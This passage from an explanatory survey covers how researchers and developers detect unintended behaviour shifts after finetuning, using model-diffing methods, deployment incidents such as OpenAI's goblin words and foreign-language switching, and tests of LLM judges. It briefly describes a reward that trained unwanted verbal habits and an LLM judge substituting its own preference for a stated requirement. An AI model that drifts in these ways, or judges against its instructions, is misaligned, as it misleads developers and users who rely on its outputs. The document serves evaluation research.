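The fact-editing result shows that a narrow test can miss broader changes in behaviour. On the Persona statements, the probability that the model would answer "yes" changed by only about 0.015 on average, but its longer replies changed much more. They often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because the edits included facts such as a death in Tirana, the Albanian capital. The model also turned ordinary prompts into quizzes and rating scales.

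The method found some surface traits besides the quizzes and rating scales. The model trained to forget Harry Potter left more blanks and gave shorter answers, and the reasoning model wrote out more of its steps. Pope and colleagues report no shift in language or letter case. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because they instructed GPT-5 to focus on content more than on style or formatting. The prompts were also in English, so the experiment could not have detected a model that had started answering Spanish questions in English.

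An accepted description doesn't measure how often a trait appears. GPT-5 often combined several differences in one description, and the whole description can pass because one part is accurate. A developer who reads that a model "writes quizzes and sounds clinical" still has to count the quizzes to find out how often it writes them. The number of accepted descriptions also depends on the scorer. For the edited model, the average per prompt collection was 29.3 with the Qwen scorer, but 14.0 with a Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5-nano.

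In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, had a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, and grouped similar differences into general statements. An LLM judge then tested each statement on 500 held-out prompts. They reported how often each statement applied separately from how reliably it identified the right model, because a single score mixes the two. For example, one statement about harmful advice always identified the right model but applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

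A comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite revealed a change in formatting, which a direct count confirmed. The share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with LaTeX mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge put the frequency of the difference in tables at 11.4%, close to the counted rise of 13.2 percentage points. The method also revealed that finetuning Qwen2.5-7B on risky financial advice had shortened its average reply from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. Reply length is unrelated to finance, so a test for bad advice alone would probably have missed this change.

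Other researchers had finetuned a Gemma model to assume its user was female, and the method did not detect this assumption. It did find that the replies were shorter and less detailed, and contained more factual errors. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that the model never stated it in its replies.

### Looking inside the models

A trait may be detectable in a model's hidden states even if it never appears in the test replies. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for such traits without using the finetuning data. They run about 200 million tokens of general text through the model before and after finetuning and record the hidden states at layer 14.

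They then train a *crosscoder*, a version of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared list of features. For a piece of text with hidden states $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(E(a_{\text{before}}, a_{\text{after}})\big), \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{before}} = zD_{\text{before}}, \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{after}} = zD_{\text{after}}$$

The encoder $E$ turns the two states into roughly 100,000 feature values, and TopK sets all but the strongest to zero. The two decoders, $D_{\text{before}}$ and $D_{\text{after}}$, use the remaining features to rebuild each model's state. Training makes the rebuilt states as close as possible to the real ones.

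To see whether finetuning strengthened a feature $j$, Kassem and colleagues remove it from the reconstruction and calculate how much of it is needed to fill the gap:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta}\, \lVert a - \hat{a}_{-j} - \beta d_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{a}_{-j}$ is the reconstruction without the feature and $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction. They calculate $\beta_j$ for each model. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.9, finetuning has amplified the feature. A language model then reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "text in biblical or religious contexts".

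The method, MNEME, was tested on side effects that were already known. In three models trained to forget knowledge useful for weapons, it identified which academic subjects the models had become worse at with 92% to 98% accuracy, against 47% for random guessing. For a model finetuned on insecure code, the results section gives an accuracy of 68.2% at identifying harmful behaviour, but the introduction gives 50%. The 68.2% equals the share of harmful cases found, and there were no false alarms. Both can be true only if the test contained no harmless cases, so it could not measure how often MNEME raises false alarms.

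MNEME reached 92.9% on a model finetuned on ordinary instructions. GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing the side effects from the kind of training data, so inspecting the model's internals gave no advantage in this case.

Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Suppose a feature for Spanish text grows stronger after finetuning on Spanish mathematics answers. The model may now answer English questions in Spanish, or it may only process Spanish input differently. Changing the feature directly and observing the replies would help show which has happened. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes this kind of check, called activation steering, for features that seem relevant to behaviour. Deng and colleagues similarly subtracted a Chinese feature and found that switches to Chinese became rarer.

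Narrow finetuning is especially hard for these methods because most features remain common to both models, and a small change in a shared feature is easy to overlook. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which introduces a crosscoder designed for narrow finetuning, describes a score that is close to 1 for features found only in the original model and about 0.5 for shared ones.

A simpler approach compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on general text and calculate the change in score for every token $v$ after each stretch of text $x$:

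$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_{\text{after}}(v \mid x) - \ell_{\text{before}}(v \mid x)$$

One method records the tokens whose scores rose most at each position and counts how often each one appears. A second version groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together.

This version found an unintended trace of capitalised text in a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. One group of tokens consisted almost entirely of capitalised words and fragments, such as "ANY" and "PLICATION", which Kocher and colleagues traced to headings in the training documents. A test of the model's knowledge of cakes would not have detected this pattern.

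The trace doesn't show that the model writes in capitals more often, because a token's score can rise a great deal and still be too low for the token to appear in a reply. The natural next step is to question both models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent forms hypotheses about the finetuning, and its instructions require it to confirm each one by comparing the two models' answers.

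### A switch that the test prompts do not trigger

Suppose the mathematics model now answers in Spanish only when an English chat message involves a calculation, such as adjusting a recipe for 12 guests. CapTrack includes English mathematics problems, so the model might well answer some of them in Spanish. The accuracy score would not reflect the switch, but a developer who had kept the replies could find it later with a language identification program.

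An open-ended comparison could find the switch even if nobody had thought to check for Spanish, but only if the prompts include calculations. Even then, it could miss a rare switch. If 5% of the replies in a context are in Spanish, a sample of 20 contains no Spanish replies about 36% of the time. The choice of prompts mattered for the Harry Potter model, whose side effects appeared on BOLD but produced no accepted descriptions on Persona.

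Comparing the models' internals or token scores might reveal a stronger tendency towards Spanish even when no prompt triggers the full switch. But the general text used for the comparison limits what it can find. Kocher and colleagues found that English web text was enough for most of the models they studied, while multilingual text could reveal further behaviours that depended on the language of the query. If the model switches to Spanish only after a particular system prompt, a comparison on ordinary web text may miss it. Many developers also can't use these methods, because finetuning services for closed models such as GPT-4.1 don't give access to hidden states.

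The methods work best together. Traces inside the model can help the developer choose which prompts to try, and a language model can read the replies to find traits worth counting. The developer should then measure those traits on fresh prompts. A trait may have stood out in the first set of replies because it was unusually common there by chance, in which case counting it in those same replies would exaggerate the shift.

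## Observations of released systems

Users of a released model often notice shifts that nobody thought to test for. They send millions of prompts that no researcher wrote, and the developer can count words across all the replies. A trait that appears in one reply in 10,000 is measurable at that scale, because a million replies will contain about 100 examples. But the developer no longer controls the comparison. When replies change after an update, the prompts, the users and the software that runs the model may have changed too.

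### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

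OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 175% rise could be from 4 to 11 mentions per million replies or from 4 to 11 per hundred. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI tells ChatGPT models to stop talking about goblins* also notes that the words may still have appeared in only a small share of replies.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per reply were therefore about 78 times as common with the personality as without it:

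$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the goblin mentions more evenly. But these figures alone don't show that training caused the pattern. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, and asking any model to be playful might make it mention goblins more often.

The audit of the training rewards is better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The replies compared were written for the same task, so differences in users' topics can't explain the result. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Even with 21 datasets, the fewest that could give that percentage (16 of 21), a reward with no preference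 would reach it in only about 1% of such audits. The percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference was. The reward may have favoured a playful style that happened to include goblins, rather than the words themselves, but training on it would make the words more common either way.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the audit didn't explain why goblins also appeared without it. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it would fit this finding. In that case, the mentions would have spread beyond the prompt but would still be largely conditional on it.

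OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other replies. This is the most likely explanation, but another part of training could have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations.

The habit could also be self-reinforcing. Developers reuse replies from reinforcement learning as example answers in later finetuning, so a rewarded reply that mentions goblins can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4.

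### Frogs and other false alarms

The same investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as habitual words. "Frog" was also suspected, but most of its uses turned out to be legitimate. A word count includes relevant mentions, such as those in answers to questions about tadpoles, but the trait of interest is mentioning creatures where they are irrelevant.

If the developer gives both models the same prompts, legitimate mentions of frogs mostly cancel out because both models make them. In real traffic the prompts change, so an increase in biology homework questions could raise the count with no change in the model. Reading a sample of the matches for each word is therefore worthwhile before treating its count as a trait rate.

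A word list can also miss habits that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI's first check included goblins because one researcher had noticed them, but pigeons were found only later. An English list would also miss habits in other languages, such as the repetitive Chinese phrasing that Wilkins describes in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*.

### When the users or the instructions change

The overall rate of mentions in a product depends on its mix of users:

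$$R = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

$w_g$ is the share of replies that go to group $g$, and $r_g$ is the number of mentions per reply in that group. With OpenAI's figures, doubling the Nerdy personality's share of replies from 2.5% to 5% would raise the overall rate by about 66%, even if the model stayed the same. Roughly the reverse happened in mid-March 2026, when OpenAI retired the personality and mentions of goblins became rarer in replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Someone who saw only the overall rate might have attributed the drop to new training.

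OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It therefore added an instruction for Codex to avoid goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had published on GitHub before explaining the instruction.

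If Codex rarely mentions goblins with the instruction in place, that may only show that the model is following the instruction. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, so users can try the same prompts with and without the instruction and see the model's default behaviour.

### Foreign words in OpenAI's products

In January 2025, users of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, noticed Chinese in the reasoning it displayed. Gizmodo quoted one user whose conversation of more than five messages had contained no Chinese. TechSpot reported that Ted Xiao pointed to the outside companies that supply AI labs with expert reasoning data as a possible explanation, while others thought the model might use whichever language was most efficient for a problem.

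Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out to TechCrunch that nobody outside OpenAI could test these explanations for o1's switches into Chinese, in comments reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025). Users saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning, so the Chinese could have come from the summary rather than the reasoning itself. DeepSeek's report of language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero makes it plausible that training caused the switching in o1, but doesn't demonstrate it.

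In spring 2026, ChatGPT users began to find foreign words in its ordinary replies. *مستخدمون يرصدون إدراج كلمات عربية في محادثات إنكليزية عبر ChatGPT*, a summary of a New York Post story by the Syrian news agency SANA, describes Arabic words in conversations held entirely in English. *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT*, from the Uruguayan newspaper El País, also mentions Hebrew, Chinese and Russian. El País calls the problem a programming fault, while SANA cites specialists who suggest that foreign words may sometimes be more efficient for the model to process. Neither report includes a test of its explanation.

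Some users saw the foreign words on more than one device, so a faulty phone is unlikely to be the cause. The fault could still be in the model or in OpenAI's servers, which every device relies on. When users asked ChatGPT, it replied that the words had slipped in by mistake, but that reply is not evidence of the cause. Screenshots can't be used to calculate a trait rate, because people rarely post normal replies.

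OpenAI did confirm another problem that year. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported gambling slogans in messages and code from Codex. OpenAI's support staff confirmed seeing the Chinese characters in another user's logs and asked that user to try the same inputs on other models. The user had been running GPT-5.3-Codex and found no Chinese when repeating the task with version 5.2. The slogans had appeared only in long conversations.

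This was a sensible comparison, but one trial isn't enough to test for an intermittent fault. Someone else saw GPT-5.2's chat model produce similar slogans when it was supposed to call a tool. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, another thread on the forum, a user could not reproduce the problem after removing two settings from the request. The settings may have triggered it, or the fault may just not have recurred that time.

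爱范儿's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, suggests a cause outside the finetuning data. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, gives frequently repeated strings their own tokens. The tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has single tokens for many gambling and pornography slogans because spam websites repeat them often. If OpenAI then removed most of those websites from the model's training data, the model would never have learned what the tokens mean, and it might output one when it fails to end a reply properly.

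The journalists inferred this explanation. If it is right, searching the finetuning data for gambling slogans would not reveal the cause. OpenAI's support staff said on 25 July that they expected a future model update to fix the problem. In August the slogans began appearing in the titles ChatGPT gives conversations, though they became less frequent in September.

### Thai words caused by a software fault

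A model can start producing foreign words without further training. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on 25 August 2025 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who wrote in English might see "สวัสดี" (Thai for "hello") in the middle of a reply. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

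A fault like this can affect very few tokens and still be easy for users to notice. If it inserts a wrong token once in every 10,000, about 5% of 500-token replies will contain at least one. The models ran without this fault on other companies' platforms, as one would expect if the software caused it.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because its models often recover well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. Two other software faults were degrading replies at the same time. One sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. The complaints therefore varied too much to point to a single cause. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment checks.

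OpenAI also traced some language switching in Codex to a software bug (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The bug was in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the model can output so that the text fits a required format. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions. In one of them, an English explanation of some code ended with a sentence in Korean. The bug had produced a token sequence unlike those in the model's training data, so the model itself may have switched to Korean in response.

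The Codex team looked for causes by testing parts of the system separately. They compared hardware types, versions of the Codex program and two months of prompt changes, and checked whether web search made a difference.

### Repeating the test on saved checkpoints

A developer who suspects that finetuning caused a model to produce unexpected foreign words can first run the checkpoints from before and after finetuning on the prompts where users saw the problem, keeping the software, system prompt and sampling settings the same. If only the later checkpoint produces the foreign words across many repeated runs, the change is in the model's parameters. If both produce them, running one checkpoint on the old and new software can show whether the software is responsible.

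If the test finds no fault in either checkpoint, the result is harder to interpret, because some faults occur only under particular conditions on the live servers. Another of Anthropic's bugs appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The developer therefore also needs to repeat the test on the production system.

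Users of closed products usually can't make this comparison. In August 2026, ChatGPT users noticed that it was swearing more, even in a recipe's description of sliced green onions. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* reports that this roughly coincided with the default model for free users changing from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna. The timing suggests that the new model was the cause, but a new system prompt could have had the same effect. OpenAI declined to comment.

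Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two language models. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. The descriptions are often wrong about details, so the researchers looked for recurring themes and checked them in other ways.

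In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The model seemed to infer the user's native language from slight, misleading cues.

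This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some finetuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They later found such examples in the data. Finetuning the model again without those examples would show how much of the switching they caused.

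## Tests of automated judges on language and capital letters

The rates of Spanish and capitals that Tan and colleagues report are only as accurate as GPT-4o's scores. These scores are easier to check than scores for a trait like flattery, where people would have to label many replies by hand to find out how often a judge is wrong. For Spanish and capitals, a program can score the same replies, and people can then read those on which the program and the judge disagree, plus a sample of the rest in case both are wrong.

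### The question GPT-4o answered

Tan and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge. The prompt for each reply contained the reply but not the user's request. They asked the judge to what extent the model was speaking Spanish, on a scale from 0 to 100, and defined only the ends of the scale, "completely does not" and "completely". They used a separate prompt to ask the same question about capital letters.

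Both prompts instructed GPT-4o to return a number even if it was unsure, and ended with "we want to make sure we don't miss any harmful cases". Spanish and capitals aren't harmful, and the sentence almost certainly comes from an older prompt for finding misaligned answers, which Kwon and colleagues reprint with the same wording. In a question about Spanish, it could lead GPT-4o to treat Spanish as the harm and score doubtful replies higher, or it could make no difference. Scoring the same replies with and without the sentence would be a simple way to find out.

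Changing a judge's instructions can have large and unexpected effects on its accuracy. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had language models judge whether research reports and records of coding work met written requirements, and compared the judgments with human labels. In one test, they told the judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On the coding records, this made Kimi K2.6 9.2 points less accurate and Qwen3.5-27B 11.8 points more accurate. The test used only about 170 coding items, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain, but the instruction clearly doesn't help every judge.

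Reusing prompts can also introduce simpler mistakes. Tan and colleagues print a prompt for judging the quality of solutions to a set of tasks, but its text matches the prompt from their insecure code experiment, which is for judging whether code has a security vulnerability. The mistake may be only in the paper, but readers can't tell whether the experiment also used the wrong prompt.

### From token probabilities to a label

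GPT-4o's score isn't simply the number it writes. Tan and colleagues look at the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens of its answer, keep the tokens that are whole numbers, and take a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answering with the number $k$. They count the trait as present if the score is above 50.

Suppose GPT-4o assigns a probability of 0.6 to the answer 0, 0.3 to 50 and 0.1 to 100. The score is 0 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.1 = 25, so the reply counts as not being in Spanish. If it assigns 0.45 to 0 and 0.55 to 100, the score is 55 and the reply counts as Spanish. The probabilities are then almost evenly split between "not at all" and "completely", but the reply gets the same label as one with a score of 100.

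The probability-weighted average is more stable than a single sampled answer. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.45 to a score of 0 and 0.55 to a score of 100, two sampled answers would disagree about half the time. The average would stay at 55, which is also the value that the mean of many sampled answers would approach. But averaging removes only random variation. If GPT-4o confidently mistakes a Portuguese reply for Spanish, the score will be high every time.

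The average also combines the amount of Spanish in the reply with the judge's uncertainty about it. A score of 50 can mean that GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on 50, rating the reply as half Spanish, or that it split its probability evenly between 0 and 100. Near the cut-off, small changes in probability can also change the result. With probabilities of 0.90 for the answer 50, 0.06 for 60 and 0.04 for 40, the score is 50.2 and the trait counts as present. Swapping the two small probabilities lowers the score to 49.8, and the trait counts as absent.

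Sometimes the judge's most likely answer isn't a number. Tan and colleagues discard the score if whole numbers have a total probability below 25%, while Dymkiewicz and colleagues discard it below 80%. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 30% to "100" and 70% to words such as "The". The reply scores 100 under the 25% rule, because only numbers count towards the score, but is dropped from the results under the 80% rule. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but a study should report how many replies it dropped.

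The calculation also depends on the judge. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used token probabilities when GPT-4.1-mini scored French. For two newer judges, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-luna, they took the last whole number between 0 and 100 in a single written answer. A developer who changes the judge may therefore have to change the scoring method too, and either change could cause a difference between the old and new results.

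### Counting capital letters

The two rules for capitals described earlier don't need a judge. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used the uppercase share of letters. Kwon and colleagues used an 80% threshold so that a few lowercase words wouldn't disqualify a reply, and required at least five alphabetic tokens so that one or two words couldn't decide the label.

These rules can still give the wrong label. The table applies both rules to short invented replies, treating each word as a token. The last column gives the label a sensible reader would choose.

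| Reply | Uppercase letters | Uppercase words | Capitalised under the 80% rule? | Reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, ESA, JAXA, ISRO and CNSA | 86% | 5 of 6 | Yes | Ordinary |
| SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30 ORDER BY name; | 58% | 5 of 9 | No | Ordinary |
| RUN THIS COMMAND: pip install requests | 44% | 3 of 6 | No | Capitals |
| WARNING: Unplug the kettle before you clean it. | 21% | 1 of 8 | No | Ordinary |
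| 72 CLIPS EN MAYO | 100% | 3 of 3 | No, too short | Capitals |
| 我们用 NASA 的 API | 64% | 2 of 4 | No, too short | Not applicable |

Both rules give the wrong result for a list of space agencies, because its acronyms are in capitals in any normal text. The database query has a high share of capital letters because programmers conventionally write its keywords in capitals. The reply with the installation command fails the 80% rule even though the model wrote all of its own words in capitals, because the command has to be in lowercase to work.

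A short capitalised heading is less of a problem. It raises the letter share to 21% in the kettle example, but the effect shrinks as the reply gets longer. The minimum length matters more for models trained on mathematics, because a bare answer such as "72 CLIPS EN MAYO" is too short to count as capitalised under the 80% rule, even though every letter is a capital.

Chinese and Arabic scripts have no upper or lower case. The last row gets 64% if the program counts Chinese characters as letters and 100% if it counts only Latin ones. A reply entirely in Chinese or Arabic gets 0%, the same as one in lowercase English. If a model that wrote capitalised Spanish switched to Arabic, its capitals score would drop to zero, and a developer looking only at that score might think the habit had gone.

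Many of these errors are easy to fix. The program can remove code before counting, skip known acronyms, and record "not applicable" when a reply has no letters that come in upper and lower case. After each fix, the developer can rerun it on every stored reply from both models. The remaining errors matter most when finetuning changes how often a model writes code or acronyms, because otherwise they mostly cancel when the two models are compared.

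Unlike a simple letter count, an LLM judge can recognise that NASA is an acronym. But the prompt that Tan and colleagues used doesn't state whether acronyms should count. A score of 86 for the list of agencies is therefore correct on a literal reading, although 0 is the score that fits what the researchers wanted to measure. A better prompt would state that acronyms, code and headings don't count.

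An LLM judge can affect the result even when a program computes the score. Before counting capitals, Dymkiewicz and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna remove replies that were too garbled to score. It rejected 41 of 600 replies in one condition of the French experiment and 23 of 600 in another. The second condition had 577 replies left, but only 576 have a capitals score. The missing reply probably contained no letters, which would make its share of capitals zero divided by zero.

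### Replies that are only partly in Spanish

If a model answers a question in English and then repeats the answer in Spanish, a reasonable score for Spanish is about 50. Tan and colleagues used a cut-off that counts Spanish as absent at a score of exactly 50. If every reply followed this pattern, the measured rate of Spanish could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many replies GPT-4o scored above 50.

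Dymkiewicz and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores directly. They also tell the judge that 50 means roughly half the reply is in French. However, they ask for coherent and grammatical French, so a low score can mean either little French or bad French. That is sensible for a wanted trait, but it makes the score less suitable for detecting an unintended switch of language, because a user who asked in English would probably be as surprised by bad French as by good French.

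Quotations are harder. Suppose the reply is "In Spanish, you would say: Hace mucho frío hoy, así que lleva un abrigo." Nine of its 14 words are Spanish, so a language identification program that gives the reply a single label might well choose Spanish. A person would probably call it an English answer containing a Spanish sentence. If the question given to the judge is unclear, a score of either 0 or 64 (the percentage of Spanish words) could be justified.

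If the model replies with just the translation, a score of 100 is correct, but the model has only done what the user asked. GPT-4o couldn't account for this because its prompt didn't include the request. The simplest fix is to leave translation requests out of the test set.

Adding the user's request to the judge's prompt would solve this problem but allow a different error. Peng and colleagues describe an AI agent that wrote in English despite a requirement that everything the user could see be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from April 2026, judged the requirement met because English matched the language of the user's prompt. It replaced the stated requirement with a general preference for replying in the user's language, and probably did not mistake English for Chinese.

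This single example doesn't show how common such errors are, but a judge with the same preference could make mistakes in a test for Spanish replies if some users write in Spanish. Asked whether a reply is in Spanish, it might give a Spanish reply a low score because Spanish was appropriate. It is probably safest to show one judge only the reply and ask which language it is in, and to decide separately which language the user expected. *OLA* takes a similar approach, with native speakers deciding the expected language.

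Filters for bad replies can also distort measurements of language switching. In misalignment experiments, Kwon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the coherence of each answer and counted an answer as misaligned only if its coherence was at least 50. The lowest point on the coherence scale includes text that is "not even valid English". A judge that applies this literally could give a clear Spanish answer a score of 0. In a study of language switching, the filter would then remove the replies the researchers wanted to count. The judge's instructions need to state that a reply in any language can be coherent.

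### Accuracy against human labels

The study by Peng and colleagues gives the best idea of how accurate recent judges are on explicit requirements. It covers 2,458 pairs of a text and a requirement. Two groups of people independently decided whether each text met its requirement, agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and settled the rest by looking at the evidence again. The researchers then tested 18 models as judges, using the average of sensitivity and specificity within each category of requirement:

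$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is more informative than the share of correct labels when a trait is rare. If 2% of replies are in Spanish, a judge that always answers "not Spanish" labels 98% of them correctly. Its specificity is 100% but its sensitivity is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
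|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge did about as well as the human annotators on each kind of text. Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than guessing on the reports, so a small model may be a poor judge.

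These figures don't show how well the same models would recognise Spanish in a short chat reply, which is a much easier task. The research reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400, and the evidence for a requirement could be spread throughout. The published scores also group the requirements into broad categories, with no separate accuracy for language requirements.

The kinds of error may carry over to language judging better than the error rates do. Peng and colleagues found that judges often accepted partial evidence as if it were complete. The same mistake here would be to score a reply as fully Spanish because it opens with "¡Hola!", even though the rest is in English. Judges also added conditions that weren't in the requirement. A language judge might similarly mark a reply down for clumsy Spanish when asked only whether it was in Spanish.

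Asking a judge about several traits in one call saves money but can lower its accuracy. On the coding records, asking about two requirements at once lowered Kimi K2.6's accuracy by 20 points and Seed 2.0 Pro's by 1.9. On the research reports, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.8. Combining questions should cause less trouble with short replies than with long coding records, but a question about capital letters could still influence the judge's answer about Spanish. Tan and colleagues asked about each trait separately, which avoids this risk.

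### Agreement between judges

Many studies check a judge against other judges rather than against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Thede and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for 14 of the 52 measures in CapTrack, including refusals, unsupported claims and the quality of reasoning. To choose it, they gave several judges 100 replies from each relevant benchmark, all written by one Llama model. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated strongly with those of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were much more expensive to run.

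Thede and colleagues compared ten judges. When they recalculated the effects of finetuning with different judges, the results had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between judges. This was small compared with the differences they were studying, so their conclusions depend little on which of these judges they used.

The small spread between the judges is useful to know, but it doesn't show that they were right. If every judge counted an English answer with a long Spanish quotation as Spanish, the spread would be zero and all of them would be wrong. Language models learn from similar text, so it is quite plausible that they would make the same mistake on an unclear question. The 1.1-point spread is also an average, so the judges could have differed much more on some traits.

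Correlation is an even weaker check when a study uses a cut-off. Suppose one judge scores every reply 20 points higher than another. Their scores are perfectly correlated, but if the cut-off is 50, a reply that gets 40 from one and 60 from the other counts as Spanish under only one judge. If this happens with many replies, the two judges will give very different trait rates.

Peng and colleagues used human labels to check whether judges made the same mistakes. The average overlap in errors between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 was 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding records. If they measured overlap as the errors two judges shared divided by all the errors either made, each judge shared roughly 28% of its errors with another judge on the reports and 34% on the coding records.

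A developer who reads only the replies on which two of these judges disagree would therefore find most of each judge's mistakes but miss more than a quarter of them. The judges shared 28% of their errors, far more than chance would predict. With error rates of 5% to 9% on the reports, unrelated judges would share only about 5% to 9% of their errors.

Asking the same judge repeatedly has a similar limit. If a judge labels a certain reply correctly with probability $p$, and its answers are independent, the majority of $n$ answers (an odd number) is correct with probability

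$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

A majority vote over nine answers raises the chance of a correct label from 60% to 73% when $p = 0.6$, but lowers it from 40% to 27% when $p = 0.4$. Voting therefore makes a judge more consistent even when it is usually wrong about a given kind of reply.

GPT-OSS-120B shows this pattern on the coding records. Peng and colleagues ran it nine times and found that it was usually wrong on 19.8% of the items. On those items, a single answer was correct 10.5% of the time, while a majority vote of seven was correct only 2.4% of the time. They used the same runs to select the items and to test the voting, which exaggerates the difference, but the formula also predicts that voting lowers accuracy on such items.

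A judge whose overall score barely changes between runs can still be inaccurate, so getting nearly the same result twice doesn't show that it is reliable. Seed 2.0 Pro's balanced accuracy on the coding records was only 78.7%, yet it had the smallest estimated variation between runs of the six judges for which Peng and colleagues report this, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points.

### Testing the program as well

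Programs also need testing, since a rule can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used programs, with no LLM judge, to make 369,753 checks covering 36 kinds of instruction, such as writing an exact number of words or avoiding a certain letter. Vasileva chose programs because a judge might have trouble with the same combinations of instructions that the tested models fail to follow.

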